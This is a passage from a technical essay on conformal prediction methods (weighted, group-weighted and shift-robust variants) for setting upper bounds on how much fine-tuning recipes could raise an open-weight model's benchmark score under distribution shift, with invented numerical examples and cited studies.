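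Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, prove a version of this result for coverage conditional on the calibration set. If a method promises a miss rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence, it can leave out almost any given outcome at most 15% of the time. The 15% is a sum because 5% of calibration sets may produce a rule that misses more than 10% of the time, and the other rules may still leave the outcome out in 10% of cases. Qiu and colleagues note that a similar result holds for discrete outcomes, which include benchmark scores.

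Under covariate shift, an informative bound is still possible if we know the likelihood ratio between the future and past mixes, which the next section covers, or if we accept coverage that only approaches 90% as the sample grows. Both papers develop methods for the second option, but these methods require overlap, meaning that any kind of case that can occur in future could also have occurred in the past. A new class of recipe has no past cases, so a larger sample of old recipes would not bring coverage any closer to the target.

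### When nothing changes but every group needs its own guarantee

Barber and colleagues assume that past and future cases come from a single distribution, so ordinary conformal prediction works on average. Stronger guarantees, such as 90% coverage for each recipe separately, are harder to get. As the first section mentioned, no useful method can guarantee coverage at every value of continuously varying inputs. Barber and colleagues examine a weaker requirement of 90% coverage within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, however the group is defined.

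A simple way to meet it is to lower the overall miss rate from α to αδ. Even if all the misses fell in a single group of share δ, the miss rate within that group would be αδ/δ = α. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better, as measured by the average length of its intervals. In the invented example, with all cases exchangeable, this approach gives the following bounds:

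| Smallest group with 90% coverage | Overall coverage needed | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| everyone | 90% | 49 |
| half of all cases | 95% | 52 |
| 10% of cases | 99% | between 57 and 61 |
| 5% of cases | 99.5% | 61 |
| 1% of cases | 99.9% | 100 (trivial) |

A developer with 200 calibration cases who wants protection for any group as small as 1% of cases gets only the trivial bound, even without distribution shift.

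The demand is much easier to meet for a short list of groups fixed in advance. For the ten known recipes, the developer can use each recipe's own 20 cases, as described earlier. An eleventh recipe could be added to the list, but its bound would be 100 until results came in. Han and colleagues also distinguish their result from this older kind of limit, which arises within one unknown distribution, whereas theirs arises because the observations don't determine which distribution applies to the future.

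### If the second world seems implausible

A developer may well be right that no real recipe will turn a predicted 40 into 100. But if the developer excludes the second world as implausible, the bound depends on that judgement, so the release document should state the judgement next to the bound, preferably as a number.

Suppose the developer gives the second world a probability of 5% and treats all other cases as exchangeable with the old ones. The bound of 52 covers 95% of the ordinary cases and none of the second-world cases, so its overall coverage is 0.95 × 0.95, or just over 90%. If the second world's probability were above 10%, no bound below 100 could reach 90% coverage, because the second world alone would cause misses more than 10% of the time. The choice between 52 and 100 therefore depends on a probability that can't be estimated from the 200 residuals. A later section replaces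 this all-or-nothing choice with an assumed limit on the shift.

The easiest way to raise a score to 100 is to fine-tune the model on the benchmark's answers. A developer would want to exclude such recipes because they don't reflect real capability, but it has to write the exclusion into the guarantee and have some way to recognise them. Recipes that don't train on the answers have also produced very large gains, such as the 62 points that reinforcement learning added to DeepSeek's model on AIME 2024.

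Experiments on classifiers show that an ordinary, unplanned shift can change coverage unpredictably. Han and colleagues calibrated classifiers for 90% coverage on one dataset and tested them on another. Between two action-recognition datasets recorded with different sensors, coverage fell to 50%, and to almost zero for the worst class. Between clip art and photographs of household and office objects, it rose to 98%. They report that the calibration thresholds gave no advance indication of whether coverage would rise or fall. None of these shifts came from an adversary, so large failures are a practical concern for developers.

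### More calibration data

The two-world proof holds for any number of past cases. With 200 million residuals instead of 200, the developer would know the distribution of old residuals almost perfectly, but that distribution would still be the same in both worlds. More recipes did help in hierarchical conformal prediction, but the second world violates that method's exchangeability assumption no matter how many recipes there are.

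Information about future cases doesn't help either, unless it includes the scores. Applied to the developer's case, the result by Han and colleagues holds even if the developer knows exactly which models people will fine-tune and how much compute they will use. Richer measurements of the new base model don't solve the problem either. If the developer adds a new test to D, the proof applies to the larger D, unless the developer assumes a connection between the test and what an untried recipe can achieve. Such an assumption may be reasonable, and past recipes can support it somewhat, but they can't show that it will hold for a new class.

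### Detecting the shift

The developer could also check for a shift before relying on the bound, for example by counting record-setting recipes as described earlier. A check computed from D alone raises an alarm with the same probability in both worlds, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate in the first world detects the second world only 5% of the time. The absence of a trend among the first ten recipes can't rule out a jump at the eleventh, because the ten old results have the same distribution whether or not the jump is coming.

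Detection becomes possible once somebody has tried the new recipe and published scores. A 90% bound then requires the usual minimum of nine results from that recipe, on models exchangeable with the one in question. A developer that also wants confidence in the particular bound it computes needs more results. Han and colleagues give a rule for setting thresholds for several classes at once. For ten new recipes and 95% confidence that all ten bounds have at least 90% coverage, their rule requires 57 results per recipe to return a nontrivial bound.

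For an open-weight release, many of these results will come from people who already have the weights. The developer can learn from the results that its bound was too low and set a better one for the next model, but they can't restore the guarantee it gave at release. Each result also applies only to the recipe that produced it, so the next new class of recipe will again start with no results.

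## Reweighting past recipes to match the expected future mix

A developer can sometimes foresee part of how its recipes will change. Suppose most of its past recipes are supervised, but it expects most future ones to use reinforcement learning. It can then give the few reinforcement-learning recipes in its records more weight when it sets the bound. This works if the change is a covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of scores for each kind of case stays the same.

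Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that coverage depends only on how well the threshold approximates the right percentile of the new residual. Exchangeability makes the past residuals a fair sample for estimating that percentile. After a covariate shift, the past residuals are no longer a fair sample, but the right weights can correct for this.

### The weighted threshold

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, introduced the method, weighted conformal prediction. Let x stand for the features of a case, meaning whatever the developer records about it apart from its score. The weight of a case is its likelihood ratio,

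w(x) = (probability of x among future cases) / (probability of x among past cases),

with densities in place of probabilities if the features are continuous. The one-sided version then runs as follows.

1. Compute the weights w₁, …, wₙ of the past cases and the weight w* of the new case. Let W be the sum of all n + 1.
2. Give each past residual a mass of wᵢ/W.
3. Put the remaining mass, w*/W, at infinity for the new residual.
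4. Find the threshold as in hierarchical conformal prediction, at the residual where the running total of the masses reaches 1 − α. If the total never gets there, the bound is trivial.

If all the weights are equal, every mass is 1/(n + 1) and the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction.

The theorem assumes that the past cases are independent draws from one distribution and the new case is an independent draw from another. It guarantees P(Y ≤ U) ≥ 1 − α for any number of cases and any predictor, on three conditions:

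- *Known likelihood ratio.* The developer knows w(x), at least up to a constant factor, which cancels in the masses. (A later section covers weights that depend only on a recipe's age and need no likelihood ratio.)
- *Overlap.* No kind of future case has a past probability of zero.
- *Invariance.* The distribution of scores for given features is the same in the past and the future.

The first condition can be easier to meet than it looks. Tibshirani and his co-authors give the example of a hospital that predicts outcomes for another hospital's patients. If the two hospitals differ only in their proportions of men and women, the first hospital needs only one number from the second, its proportion of women. Likewise, a developer needs only a forecast of each class's share of future recipes, provided that recipes within a class stay the same.

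The proof differs from the ordinary one in a single step. Under exchangeability, if we shuffle the past cases and the new one together, each is equally likely to be the new one. Suppose instead that 20% of past recipes and 60% of future ones use reinforcement learning, and that the shuffled pile contains one supervised recipe and one reinforcement-learning recipe. The probability that the supervised recipe is old and the other is new is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the probability of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The reinforcement-learning recipe is therefore six times as likely to be the new one, which is the ratio of the two weights, 0.6/0.2 = 3 and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The residuals don't affect this ratio because, by invariance, they are equally probable in either order. In a larger pile, each case is the new one with probability proportional to its weight, so the new residual falls at or below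 the weighted 90th percentile with probability at least 90%.

The limit of 1/(n + 1) on how far coverage can exceed the target no longer applies once past recipes are reweighted. Tibshirani and colleagues found no comparable limit without further conditions on the weights, because one case can hold a large share of the total weight. A weighted bound may therefore be much more cautious than its stated coverage suggests.

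### Ten recipes, two of them with reinforcement learning

Suppose that two of the developer's ten past recipes use reinforcement learning and the other eight are supervised, and that the developer expects 60% of future recipes to use reinforcement learning. The developer scores each recipe by the largest residual among its 20 models, and the highest of the ten scores is 21 points. For now, we assume that the true past probabilities equal the observed shares of 20% and 80%.

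| | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Past recipes | 8 | 2 |
| Share of future recipes | 40% | 60% |
| Weight of each recipe | 0.5 | 3 |
| Mass at infinity if the new recipe is of this class | 0.5/10.5 = 4.8% | 3/13 = 23.1% |
| 90% bound | 61 or lower | 100 (trivial) |

The ten past weights sum to 2 × 3 + 8 × 0.5 = 10. If the new recipe uses reinforcement learning, its weight of 3 puts 3/13, or about 23%, of the mass at infinity, more than twice the 10% the developer will tolerate. The bound would then be informative only for a coverage target of at most 10/13, or about 77%. If the new recipe is supervised, the past residuals carry 95.2% of the mass, which is enough for the 90% target. The threshold is then the largest residual, 21 points, if that residual came from a reinforcement-learning recipe, and the second-largest if it came from a supervised one.

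Applying the weights to all 200 cases would be misleading, because the theorem requires independent draws and the 40 reinforcement-learning cases come from only two recipes. The bound would look informative, since those 40 cases and the 160 supervised ones have a total weight of 200, which makes the mass at infinity for a new reinforcement-learning case only 3/203, or 1.5%.

The number of recipes needed depends on how rare the class used to be. If the past sample mirrors the past mix, the n weights sum to n, and a case of weight w gets an informative 90% bound once n is at least 9w. For a class that will supply 60% of future recipes, this gives:

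| Past share of the class | Weight | Past recipes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 9 |
| 20% | 3 | 27 |
| 10% | 6 | 54 |
| 1% | 60 | 540 |
| 0% | undefined | no number is enough |

In every row but the last, five or six of the required recipes belong to the class in question. A developer can collect that many only for a class that has existed for a while.

### The guarantee is for the mix

The 90% is an average over the future mix of classes, so a single class can have lower coverage. This is why the supervised bound could be informative. Every reinforcement-learning case gets a bound of 100 and never misses, which leaves the whole 10% allowance for misses to the supervised cases. If supervised recipes have the higher residuals, the threshold is the second-highest of their eight residuals, and a ninth supervised recipe exceeds it with probability 2/9, or 22%. Since supervised recipes make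 up 40% of the future mix, the overall miss rate is 8.9% and the guarantee holds.

To get 90% coverage for supervised recipes alone, the developer would have to calibrate on just those eight, one fewer than the minimum of nine. *KMM-CP* (2026) takes this approach with chemical compounds, computing a separate weighted quantile for each class, such as toxic or non-toxic, and using the weights only for differences within the class. The developer could do the same to account for changes such as rising compute among supervised recipes, but would need more supervised recipes.

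There is also a practical difficulty. The bound depends on the class of the new recipe, which the developer doesn't know at release. It could publish one bound for each class, here 61 and 100, or use a method that gives a single bound for the whole mix. Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, offer such a method. They give each group a mass equal to its future share, divide it equally among the group's residuals, and put nothing at infinity unless a group has no past cases. The price is a weaker guarantee:

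coverage ≥ 1 − α − max(qₖ/nₖ),

where qₖ is the future share of group k, nₖ is its number of past cases, and the maximum is over groups with at least one. In the example, each reinforcement-learning recipe carries a mass of 0.6/2 = 0.3, so a nominal 90% bound has guaranteed coverage of only 60%.

Actual coverage would probably be higher. If reinforcement learning always gives larger residuals than supervised fine-tuning, the threshold is the higher of the two reinforcement-learning residuals, which gives the bound of 61. A third reinforcement-learning recipe's residual exceeds that threshold with probability 1/3, so coverage is 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 80%. Ordinary conformal prediction on the same ten numbers also gives 61, so the weights change the coverage the developer can claim but not the bound itself.

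This guarantee depends most on the smallest group. Bhattacharyya and Barber simulated groups of 100 cases each, with one group reduced to a single case. With few groups, coverage fell well short of the 80% target, about as far as when every group had only one case. They designed the simulation to be as hard as possible by placing the small group's residuals close to the threshold, and they expect average group size to matter more in typical problems. However, a new class of recipe that raises scores unusually far would also be a small group with residuals near the threshold.

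### How weighting reduces the effective sample

A common rule of thumb for the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative is the effective sample size,

(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

The effective sample size for the ten recipes is 10²/(2 × 9 + 8 × 0.25) = 100/20 = 5. This is half the actual number of recipes because two of them carry 60% of the weight.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. In each of 5,000 trials, they calibrated on a random quarter of the data and drew a test set that favoured certain frequencies and airflow conditions. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average, and weighted intervals with the true likelihood ratio covered 90.8%. But the weighted intervals' coverage varied more from trial to trial than that of ordinary intervals without a shift.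 When the researchers cut the ordinary method's calibration set to the effective sample size, its coverage without a shift varied almost exactly as much, so the smaller effective sample explains the extra variation. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) also describes this loss of reliability as a drawback of weighting.

For a developer with a single calibration set, this variation matters as much as the average. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, bound how far the true miss rate can rise above α for a given calibration set. If no likelihood ratio exceeds B and there are m calibration cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ the excess is at most

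(√(2B ln(4/δ)) + 2C) · √(B/m),

where C is a constant they leave unspecified. Without the C term, the expression is proportional to B/√m, so a largest weight of 3 requires nine times as many cases for the same assurance. Even on that favourable reading, 95% confidence in an excess of at most 5 points takes about 3,500 independent cases without a shift and about 31,500 with B = 3. The inequality is loose, as the first of these numbers shows, but the factor of nine gives some idea of what the shift costs.

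### Why a new class breaks one condition or the other

All these calculations assume that some past recipes used reinforcement learning. For a method that nobody has used before, reweighting fails whether or not the developer includes the recipe's class as a feature.

If the class is a feature, the new class has a past probability of zero, so its likelihood ratio has a zero denominator. Overlap fails, and the theorem doesn't apply. The group-weighted method still returns an answer because it places weight at infinity equal to the future share of any unseen class. This share has the same role as the probability of the second world earlier, so the bound is trivial if the share exceeds 10%.

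If the developer leaves out the class and describes each case only by its base model, overlap can hold but invariance fails. DeepSeek's two versions of Qwen2.5-32B had identical base-model features, but the distilled version scored 25.6 points higher on AIME 2024 than the one trained with reinforcement learning. When users move from one method to the other, the distribution of scores for those features changes, and weights based on the features can't correct for that. Leaving out the class is harmless only if the mix of classes for each kind of base model stays the same, and then there is no shift between recipes to correct.

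Describing recipes in more detail makes invariance more believable but reduces overlap with past recipes, and a label of intermediate detail still faces this tradeoff. The label "distillation" has past cases, but next year's teachers will be stronger than last year's, so invariance is doubtful even within the class. Invariance is more believable for "distillation from a teacher of next year's strength", but that label has no past cases.

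The developer can't tell from the data when it has left out too much. Yang and colleagues note that invariance is equivalent to the "missing at random" assumption from missing-data research, and that nobody can test it without a further condition. Invariance requires that no unmeasured factor affects both the score and whether a case belongs to the past or the future. Training data quality could easily be such a factor, since people keep improving it and rarely measure it in a comparable way.

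### Describing recipes by compute and teacher strength

Continuous features might avoid this problem. Instead of a class label, the developer could record each recipe's compute, number of training examples and teacher's benchmark score. A new recipe would then be a point in the same space as the old ones, perhaps close to some of them.

This works if the new recipe lies among the old ones. If past teachers scored between 30 and 70 and the next one scores 60, there are past cases with similar teachers, the likelihood ratio is moderate, and the weights shift the calibration towards those cases. If the next teacher scores 90, the developer has to extrapolate, because the past density there is zero and overlap fails as it does for a new class. The best available teacher usually gets stronger each year, so the recipes that most worry the developer will tend to lie above the past range.

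Whether a new recipe falls within the range of past recipes depends on its combination of features. Past recipes might include some with strong teachers and others with a lot of compute, but none with both. A new recipe with both is an extrapolation, even though each feature is within the range already seen.

A developer could formally satisfy overlap by assuming that teacher strength follows a bell curve, which never reaches zero. Suppose the strengths of past and future teachers follow bell curves with the same spread, but the future mean is d standard deviations higher. A recipe with an average future teacher then gets a weight of e^(d²/2), and for large samples the effective sample size is e^(−d²) times the actual one.

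| Shift in mean teacher strength | Weight of a recipe with an average future teacher | Past recipes needed for an informative 90% bound | Effective share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 9 | 100% |
| 1 standard deviation | 1.6 | 15 | 37% |
| 2 standard deviations | 7.4 | 67 | 1.8% |
| 3 standard deviations | 90 | about 810 | 0.01% |

The required numbers of recipes assume that the past weights sum to their expected value. After a large shift, they usually sum to much less because the expected value depends on a few very rare cases. The true requirement is therefore higher. With ten recipes, even a shift of one standard deviation typically gives a trivial bound. In practice, extrapolation begins well before the past density reaches zero.

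Reinforcement learning also fits badly into such a space, because it has no teacher whose strength can be measured. If the developer sets teacher strength to zero, a reinforcement-learning run has the same features as a supervised run on human-written examples with the same compute and number of problems, but the two can produce very different scores. Invariance fails again, as it will for any new method that works through something the developer hasn't measured. Continuous features can therefore handle gradual change within a class, such as somewhat more compute or slightly better teachers, but not the arrival of a new class.

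For a recipe outside the range, the developer can still extend a fitted curve, but the bound would depend entirely on the curve's shape because the developer has no scores there to check it. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove, for one kind of time series, that coverage can approach its target without exchangeability if the fitted percentiles approach the true ones, but the developer can't check that condition outside the range.

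### When the weights are estimates

The developer doesn't know the likelihood ratio exactly, so no method can guarantee informative bounds in finite samples, as the previous section explained. The usual remedy is to estimate the ratio from the features of past and future cases. Tibshirani and colleagues did this by training a classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier gives a case a probability p of belonging to the future group, the estimated weight is p/(1 − p). On the wing data, weights from two kinds of classifier each gave average coverage of 91.0%, and coverage varied only slightly more than with the true weights. But Tibshirani and colleagues had about 375 calibration cases, five features and a large sample from the shifted population, and one of their classifiers had exactly the right mathematical form.

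Before release, a developer has no sample of future recipes, so it must base its weights on a forecast. Bhattacharyya and Barber quote a result by Lei and Candès (2021) that if the weights are fixed without using the calibration data, coverage falls by at most half the average absolute error in the weights. For two classes with known past shares, this bound equals the error in the forecast share. If reinforcement learning supplies 80% of future recipes instead of the forecast 60%, guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 70%.

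The past shares are uncertain too. If two of ten past recipes used reinforcement learning, the 95% confidence interval for their true share runs from 2.5% to 56%, so the true weight of such a recipe could be anywhere from about 1 to 24. The group structure lets Bhattacharyya and Barber use the observed counts, and the loss of qₖ/nₖ already accounts for uncertainty in the true past shares.

Using a classifier to estimate the weights can also hide a lack of overlap. On the wing data, one of the classifiers gave about 2% of cases a probability of 1 of belonging to the shifted group, which implies an infinite weight. Tibshirani and his co-authors therefore limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, which caps the weight at 99. This was reasonable because they had constructed a shift with overlap. But a classifier would also assign a probability of 1 to a new class of recipe, and it would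 be correct because no past recipe belongs to that class. With a cap and enough past cases, the calculation would still return an informative bound for a recipe unlike anything in the records.

Two methods from the previous section's sources make better use of estimated weights. Yang and colleagues combine the estimated likelihood ratio with an estimate of the distribution of residuals given the features. They average the second estimate over the future cases to predict coverage at each threshold, correct that prediction using the weighted past cases, and choose the threshold where the corrected prediction meets the target. The resulting error in coverage is proportional to the product of the two estimation errors, so errors of 0.2 and 0.1 contribute in proportion to 0.02. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because coverage approaches the target as the sample grows if either estimate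 approaches the truth.

Qiu and colleagues use the same two ingredients to estimate the miss rate at each candidate threshold. Their method, PredSet-1Step, corrects the estimate for its main bias in a single step and adds a margin for sampling error. It then picks the tightest threshold at which the estimate plus the margin stays below α, provided that all looser thresholds pass too. The true miss rate may often exceed α slightly with Yang and colleagues' method, whereas PredSet-1Step keeps it at or below α with a confidence that approaches the chosen level, though its bounds are somewhat looser. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this guarantee may suit safety applications better.

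Both guarantees hold only in the limit of a large sample, and ten recipes are far too few. Both also require overlap and features from the future population. The theory behind PredSet-1Step further requires a bounded likelihood ratio, which rules out the bell curves in the last table. Double robustness also fails for a new class of recipe, because it needs a good estimate of either the likelihood ratio or the distribution of residuals. For a new class, the ratio is infinite and there are no residuals to learn from.

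## Adding a margin for a limited shift

Reweighting requires the developer to say how the mix of recipes will change. A developer that can't do that may still be willing to say how much the future can differ from the past. Shift-robust conformal prediction takes this limit, called the shift radius, and sets a bound that keeps its coverage under every future distribution within that radius of the past one. The developer no longer has to either rule out the second world of the impossibility proof or state a bound of 100. Instead, it publishes the radius it assumed, which others can dispute.

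This approach also partly avoids the overlap problem. A class of recipe that nobody has used has no past cases to reweight, but its residuals may still closely resemble the old ones. The radius limits how far the distribution of residuals can move, whichever recipes produce them.

### The worst case inside a ball

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, measure the shift with an f-divergence. Let P₀ be the distribution of past residuals and P the distribution of future ones. The likelihood ratio dP/dP₀ then tells us how much more probable each residual has become. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the divergence is

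D(P, P₀) = the average of f(dP/dP₀) over the past distribution.

If nothing changes, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is 0. Setting f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence, which is the variance of the likelihood ratio, and f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A ball of radius ρ contains every distribution whose divergence from P₀ is at most ρ. Weighted conformal prediction requires the ratio for each case, whereas a ball only limits how much the ratio differs from 1 on average.

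The worst case inside the ball turns out to be easy to compute:

1. Take a threshold that a share β of past residuals do not exceed.
2. Find the smallest share z of future residuals that could stay at or below it. The cheapest way to lower this share is to make all residuals below the threshold less likely by one common factor, and all those above it more likely by another. Only β and z then matter, and the ball allows any z with β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ρ.
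3. Raise β until the smallest allowed z equals 1 − α. The threshold is that percentile of the past residuals.

The required percentile depends on f, ρ and α but not on the residuals' distribution, so the method remains distribution-free apart from the assumed radius. For the chi-square divergence, the condition in step 2 simplifies to (β − z)² ≤ ρβ(1 − β). With a radius of 0.05 and 90% coverage, β is 94.9%. In the invented example, the developer would use the 191st residual instead of the 181st, and the pooled bound would rise from 49 to 52.

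The proof assumes that the past residuals are independent draws from P₀ and that the new one is an independent draw from P. Cauchois and colleagues also show that if the true shift is larger than assumed, the guarantee falls to the lowest coverage that a shift of the true size could cause. The drop is small if the radius is only slightly too small, but may be large if it is far too small.

### When a radius of r costs r of coverage

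Total variation distance is easier to interpret. It is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event, and it is the f-divergence with f(t) = |t − 1|/2. The derivation by Cauchois et al. excludes it because they require f(t) to grow faster than t, which makes the divergence infinite if any future residuals fall where past ones had zero probability. Total variation allows a share r of the future distribution to fall anywhere, including on values never seen before. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei et al., 2025) proves the coverage guarantee for this case as part of a more general result.

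The rule follows from the definition. "The residual stays at or below the threshold" is an event, so its probability can fall by at most r. To have 1 − α left after the shift, the developer has to start with 1 − α + r, which means using the residual with rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α + r)⌉.

For a 90% target and the 200 residuals of the example, treated as independent cases, this gives:

| Shift radius r | Coverage needed before the shift | Residual used | Bound | Fewest cases for an informative bound |
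|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 181st (9 points) | 49 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 191st (12 points) | 52 | 19 |
| 0.085 | 98.5% | 198th (17 points) | 57 | 66 |
| 0.095 | 99.5% | 200th (21 points) | 61 | 199 |
| 0.1 or more | 100% | none | 100 (trivial) | no number is enough |

If the radius is 0.1, the bound is trivial no matter how much data is available, because the shift could move a tenth of all future cases to the top of the scale.

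The row for 0.05 has the same bound of 52 as the earlier calculation with a 5% chance of the second world, but slightly less coverage. In that calculation, the second world replaced a random 5% of cases. A total variation ball also includes shifts that affect only cases that would have stayed within the bound, and these lower coverage to 95% − 5% = 90%.

If the developer assumes 0.05 and the true distance is 0.08, the bound of 52 still has at least 87% coverage. But the distance for a new class of recipe can easily be much larger. If the new class makes up a share s of future cases and all its residuals lie above the old ones, the distance is s. For coverage on the new class alone, s is 1.

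The table also treats models fine-tuned with the same recipe as independent, which they are not. With the 10 recipes as the units, hierarchical conformal prediction can guarantee coverage of at most 10/11, or 90.9%, before any shift. That leaves only 0.9 percentage points for the shift, so any radius above about 0.009 makes the 90% bound trivial. The developer would need 19 recipes to allow for a radius of 0.05.

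### A small lift for every model

Total variation also has the weakness that it doesn't account for how far residuals move. If a new recipe raised every model's score by 8 points, adding 8 to the old bound would make it as good as before. But total variation counts each changed residual as a different outcome, whether it moves by 8 points or by 60. If the residuals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points, roughly as in the example, shifting the curve up by 8 points gives a total variation distance of 0.38, almost four times the radius at which the bound becomes trivial.

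Aolaritei and colleagues use a Lévy–Prokhorov ball, which has two parameters. A future distribution belongs to the ball if we can reach it from the past one in two steps:

1. Move every residual by at most ε points, up or down.
2. Replace a share r of the residuals with any values at all.

With ε = 0 this is the total variation ball. The worst case for an upper bound moves every residual up by ε and then lifts a share r of them from just below the threshold to just above it. The highest possible percentile is therefore

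the (1 − α + r) percentile of the past residuals, plus ε.

With an 8-point lift and r = 0.05, the developer takes the 191st residual, which is 12 points, and adds 8. The bound is 40 + 12 + 8 = 60.

Adding a margin raises the bound without reducing its coverage, so it needs no extra calibration data. This matters most when recipes are the units, because ten recipes leave almost no coverage to spare. Suppose subtracting up to 8 points from the new recipe's residuals would make it exchangeable with the old ones. Adding 8 points to the 198th residual then gives a 90% bound of 65, even with only ten recipes.

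| Assumed shift | Bound with cases as units | Bound with recipes as units |
|---|---|---|
| none | 49 | 57 |
| r = 0.009 | between 49 and 52 | 61 |
| r = 0.05 | 52 | 100 (trivial) |
| lift of up to 8 points | 57 | 65 |
| lift of up to 8 points, and r = 0.009 | between 57 and 60 | 69 |
| lift of up to 8 points, and r = 0.05 | 60 | 100 (trivial) |

If the whole bell curve shifts up by 8 points, the pooled bound should rise from 49 to 57, which is exactly what the Lévy–Prokhorov ball gives. The smallest chi-square ball that contains the shifted curve has a radius of 1.72 and gives 61, the highest bound possible from the residuals. The total variation ball gives 100. Choosing a measure that suits the expected change can therefore matter as much as choosing the radius.

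A developer has some reason to expect this kind of change. A better training method usually helps most of the models it suits by moderately varying amounts, and helps a few far more. The lift ε can cover the common improvement, and the share r can cover the exceptional cases. Because the bound is an upper bound, r only has to include models that gain more than ε, and the bound still holds even if the new recipe makes many models worse.

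The description fits less well if a recipe's effect depends strongly on the model, as it did in DeepSeek's early experiments. If half of future cases involve large models and a new recipe makes those models score 31 points above prediction, the developer has to set either r to 0.5, which gives a trivial bound, or ε to 31, which raises the pooled bound to 80. A developer releasing a large model should use the 31 points in any case, because the average lift across all sizes would be too low for its model.

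Aolaritei and his co-authors tested the method on image classifiers with a 90% coverage target. For MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (photographs of objects), they created the shift by adding noise to every test image and changing 1% to 5% of the labels. Ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the noise and label errors increased, while the robust sets maintained coverage. On MNIST, the robust sets were also much smaller than those from a chi-square ball. But the researchers knew the right value of r because it was the share of labels they had changed. The theoretical value of ε was too loose to be useful, so they set ε to twice the noise level, which they had found was enough in practice.

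The shift in iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, was real because the test images came from cameras in new locations. Several combinations of ε and r gave 90% coverage, and the tightest sets contained about 7 of the 182 possible labels. The researchers found these combinations by measuring coverage on the shifted test images. A developer would need scores from the new recipe to do the same. The researchers leave automatic estimation of the two parameters to future work.

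### Taking out the part that can be foreseen

A single ball around the past distribution has to contain every change, including those the developer expects. In the reweighting example, reinforcement learning rises from 20% to 60% of recipes. That alone can move the distribution of residuals by 0.4 in total variation, so a ball large enough to contain that shift gives a trivial bound, even if each class of recipe performs exactly as before.

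*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024) therefore splits the shift in two. It corrects for changes in the features of the cases with likelihood-ratio weights, as in weighted conformal prediction, and uses an f-divergence ball only for changes in how outcomes depend on the features. Adding the ball raises the percentile but leaves the weights unchanged. The method is ordinary weighted conformal prediction when the radius is zero, and the method of Cauchois and colleagues when the weights are equal.

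The developer would use the weights to account for the expected growth of reinforcement learning, and the radius to allow for changes within each class, such as better training data. In the ten-recipe example, a new supervised recipe left 95.2% of the mass on past residuals. With a 90% target, the developer could therefore allow a total variation radius of up to 0.052 within the classes, at a bound of 61. For a new reinforcement-learning recipe, the bound was already trivial at a radius of zero.

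The split made a large difference in simulations by Ai and Ren. They used 50 features and a 90% coverage target, shifted the average of two features, and slightly changed the distribution of outcomes given the features. Ordinary and weighted conformal prediction both fell short of the target. Using a ball around the joint distribution often produced infinitely long intervals, because the ball had to be large enough to include the shift in features. The combined method's coverage was close to 90% when given the true radius, and stayed reasonably close as the assumed radius grew.

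They found the same ordering on census data when they predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, calibrating on residents of New York and testing on residents of South Dakota. The combined method came close to the 80% target for a wide range of radii.

This method keeps the conditions on the weights, so it still can't handle a class of recipe with no past cases. The radius also has to hold for practically every combination of features, so the assumption fails if even one kind of base model responds unusually well to a new recipe.

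Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, offer another approach, which requires neither a forecast of the mix nor a radius. They assume that the analyst has labelled data from several sources and that the new case comes from one of them or from some mixture, but the analyst doesn't know which. They compute a prediction set for each source and take the union. The set for the source that the case comes from contains the outcome with probability at least 1 − α, so the union does too. Because this holds for every source, it also holds for every mixture.

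A union can be very large when sources favour different outcomes, and Yang and Jin put much of their effort into designing scores that make the separate sets overlap. Upper bounds mostly avoid this problem, because the union of "everything up to 52" and "everything up to 57" is "everything up to 57". The developer computes a bound from each recipe's 20 models and publishes the highest.

For 90% coverage, this gives the same threshold as the quantile-of-quantiles method described earlier. The threshold is now also guaranteed to cover at least 90% of cases from each of the ten known recipes and from any mixture of them, provided that the models within a recipe are independent draws. A wrong forecast of the mix could lower the coverage guaranteed by reweighting by 20 points, but it doesn't affect this guarantee.

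The result does not cover a source that is missing from the data. Yang and Jin give the example of a clinical model trained on records from several hospitals, where the new patient must come from one of those hospitals. An eleventh recipe is like a new hospital. To cover it, the developer must either assume that recipes are exchangeable or limit the share of future cases that come from it. With a limit of 5%, the developer can use the largest residual from each recipe, which gives 20/21 coverage, or 95.2%, for the known recipes. The overall bound is then 61. Its average coverage across all future cases is at least 0.95 × 0.952, or 90.5%, even if it fails for every case from the new recipe, so the average does not protect that recipe's users.

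### Where the radius comes from

All these methods require someone to supply the radius. Cauchois and colleagues describe the right level of robustness as an open question, but they suggest two ways to estimate it from the calibration data. They reason that future data might differ from the past data as a whole by as much as parts of the past data do.

One method draws many random directions in the space of features, such as a combination of model size and compute. Along each direction, it finds the band of cases with the worst coverage, among bands that contain at least a share δ of the data. It then raises the threshold until coverage in the worst band reaches the target along most directions, for instance 95% of them. This threshold determines the radius. A faster version fits a regression to find the single direction in which prediction errors grow most, then checks the bands along that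 direction using separate data. The paper calls both methods heuristic, and the theorem behind the faster version requires strong assumptions about which direction is worst.

They tested both on new versions of well-known image collections, which other researchers built by carefully repeating the original procedure. They trained a classifier on 70% of the original images and calibrated on the other 30%.

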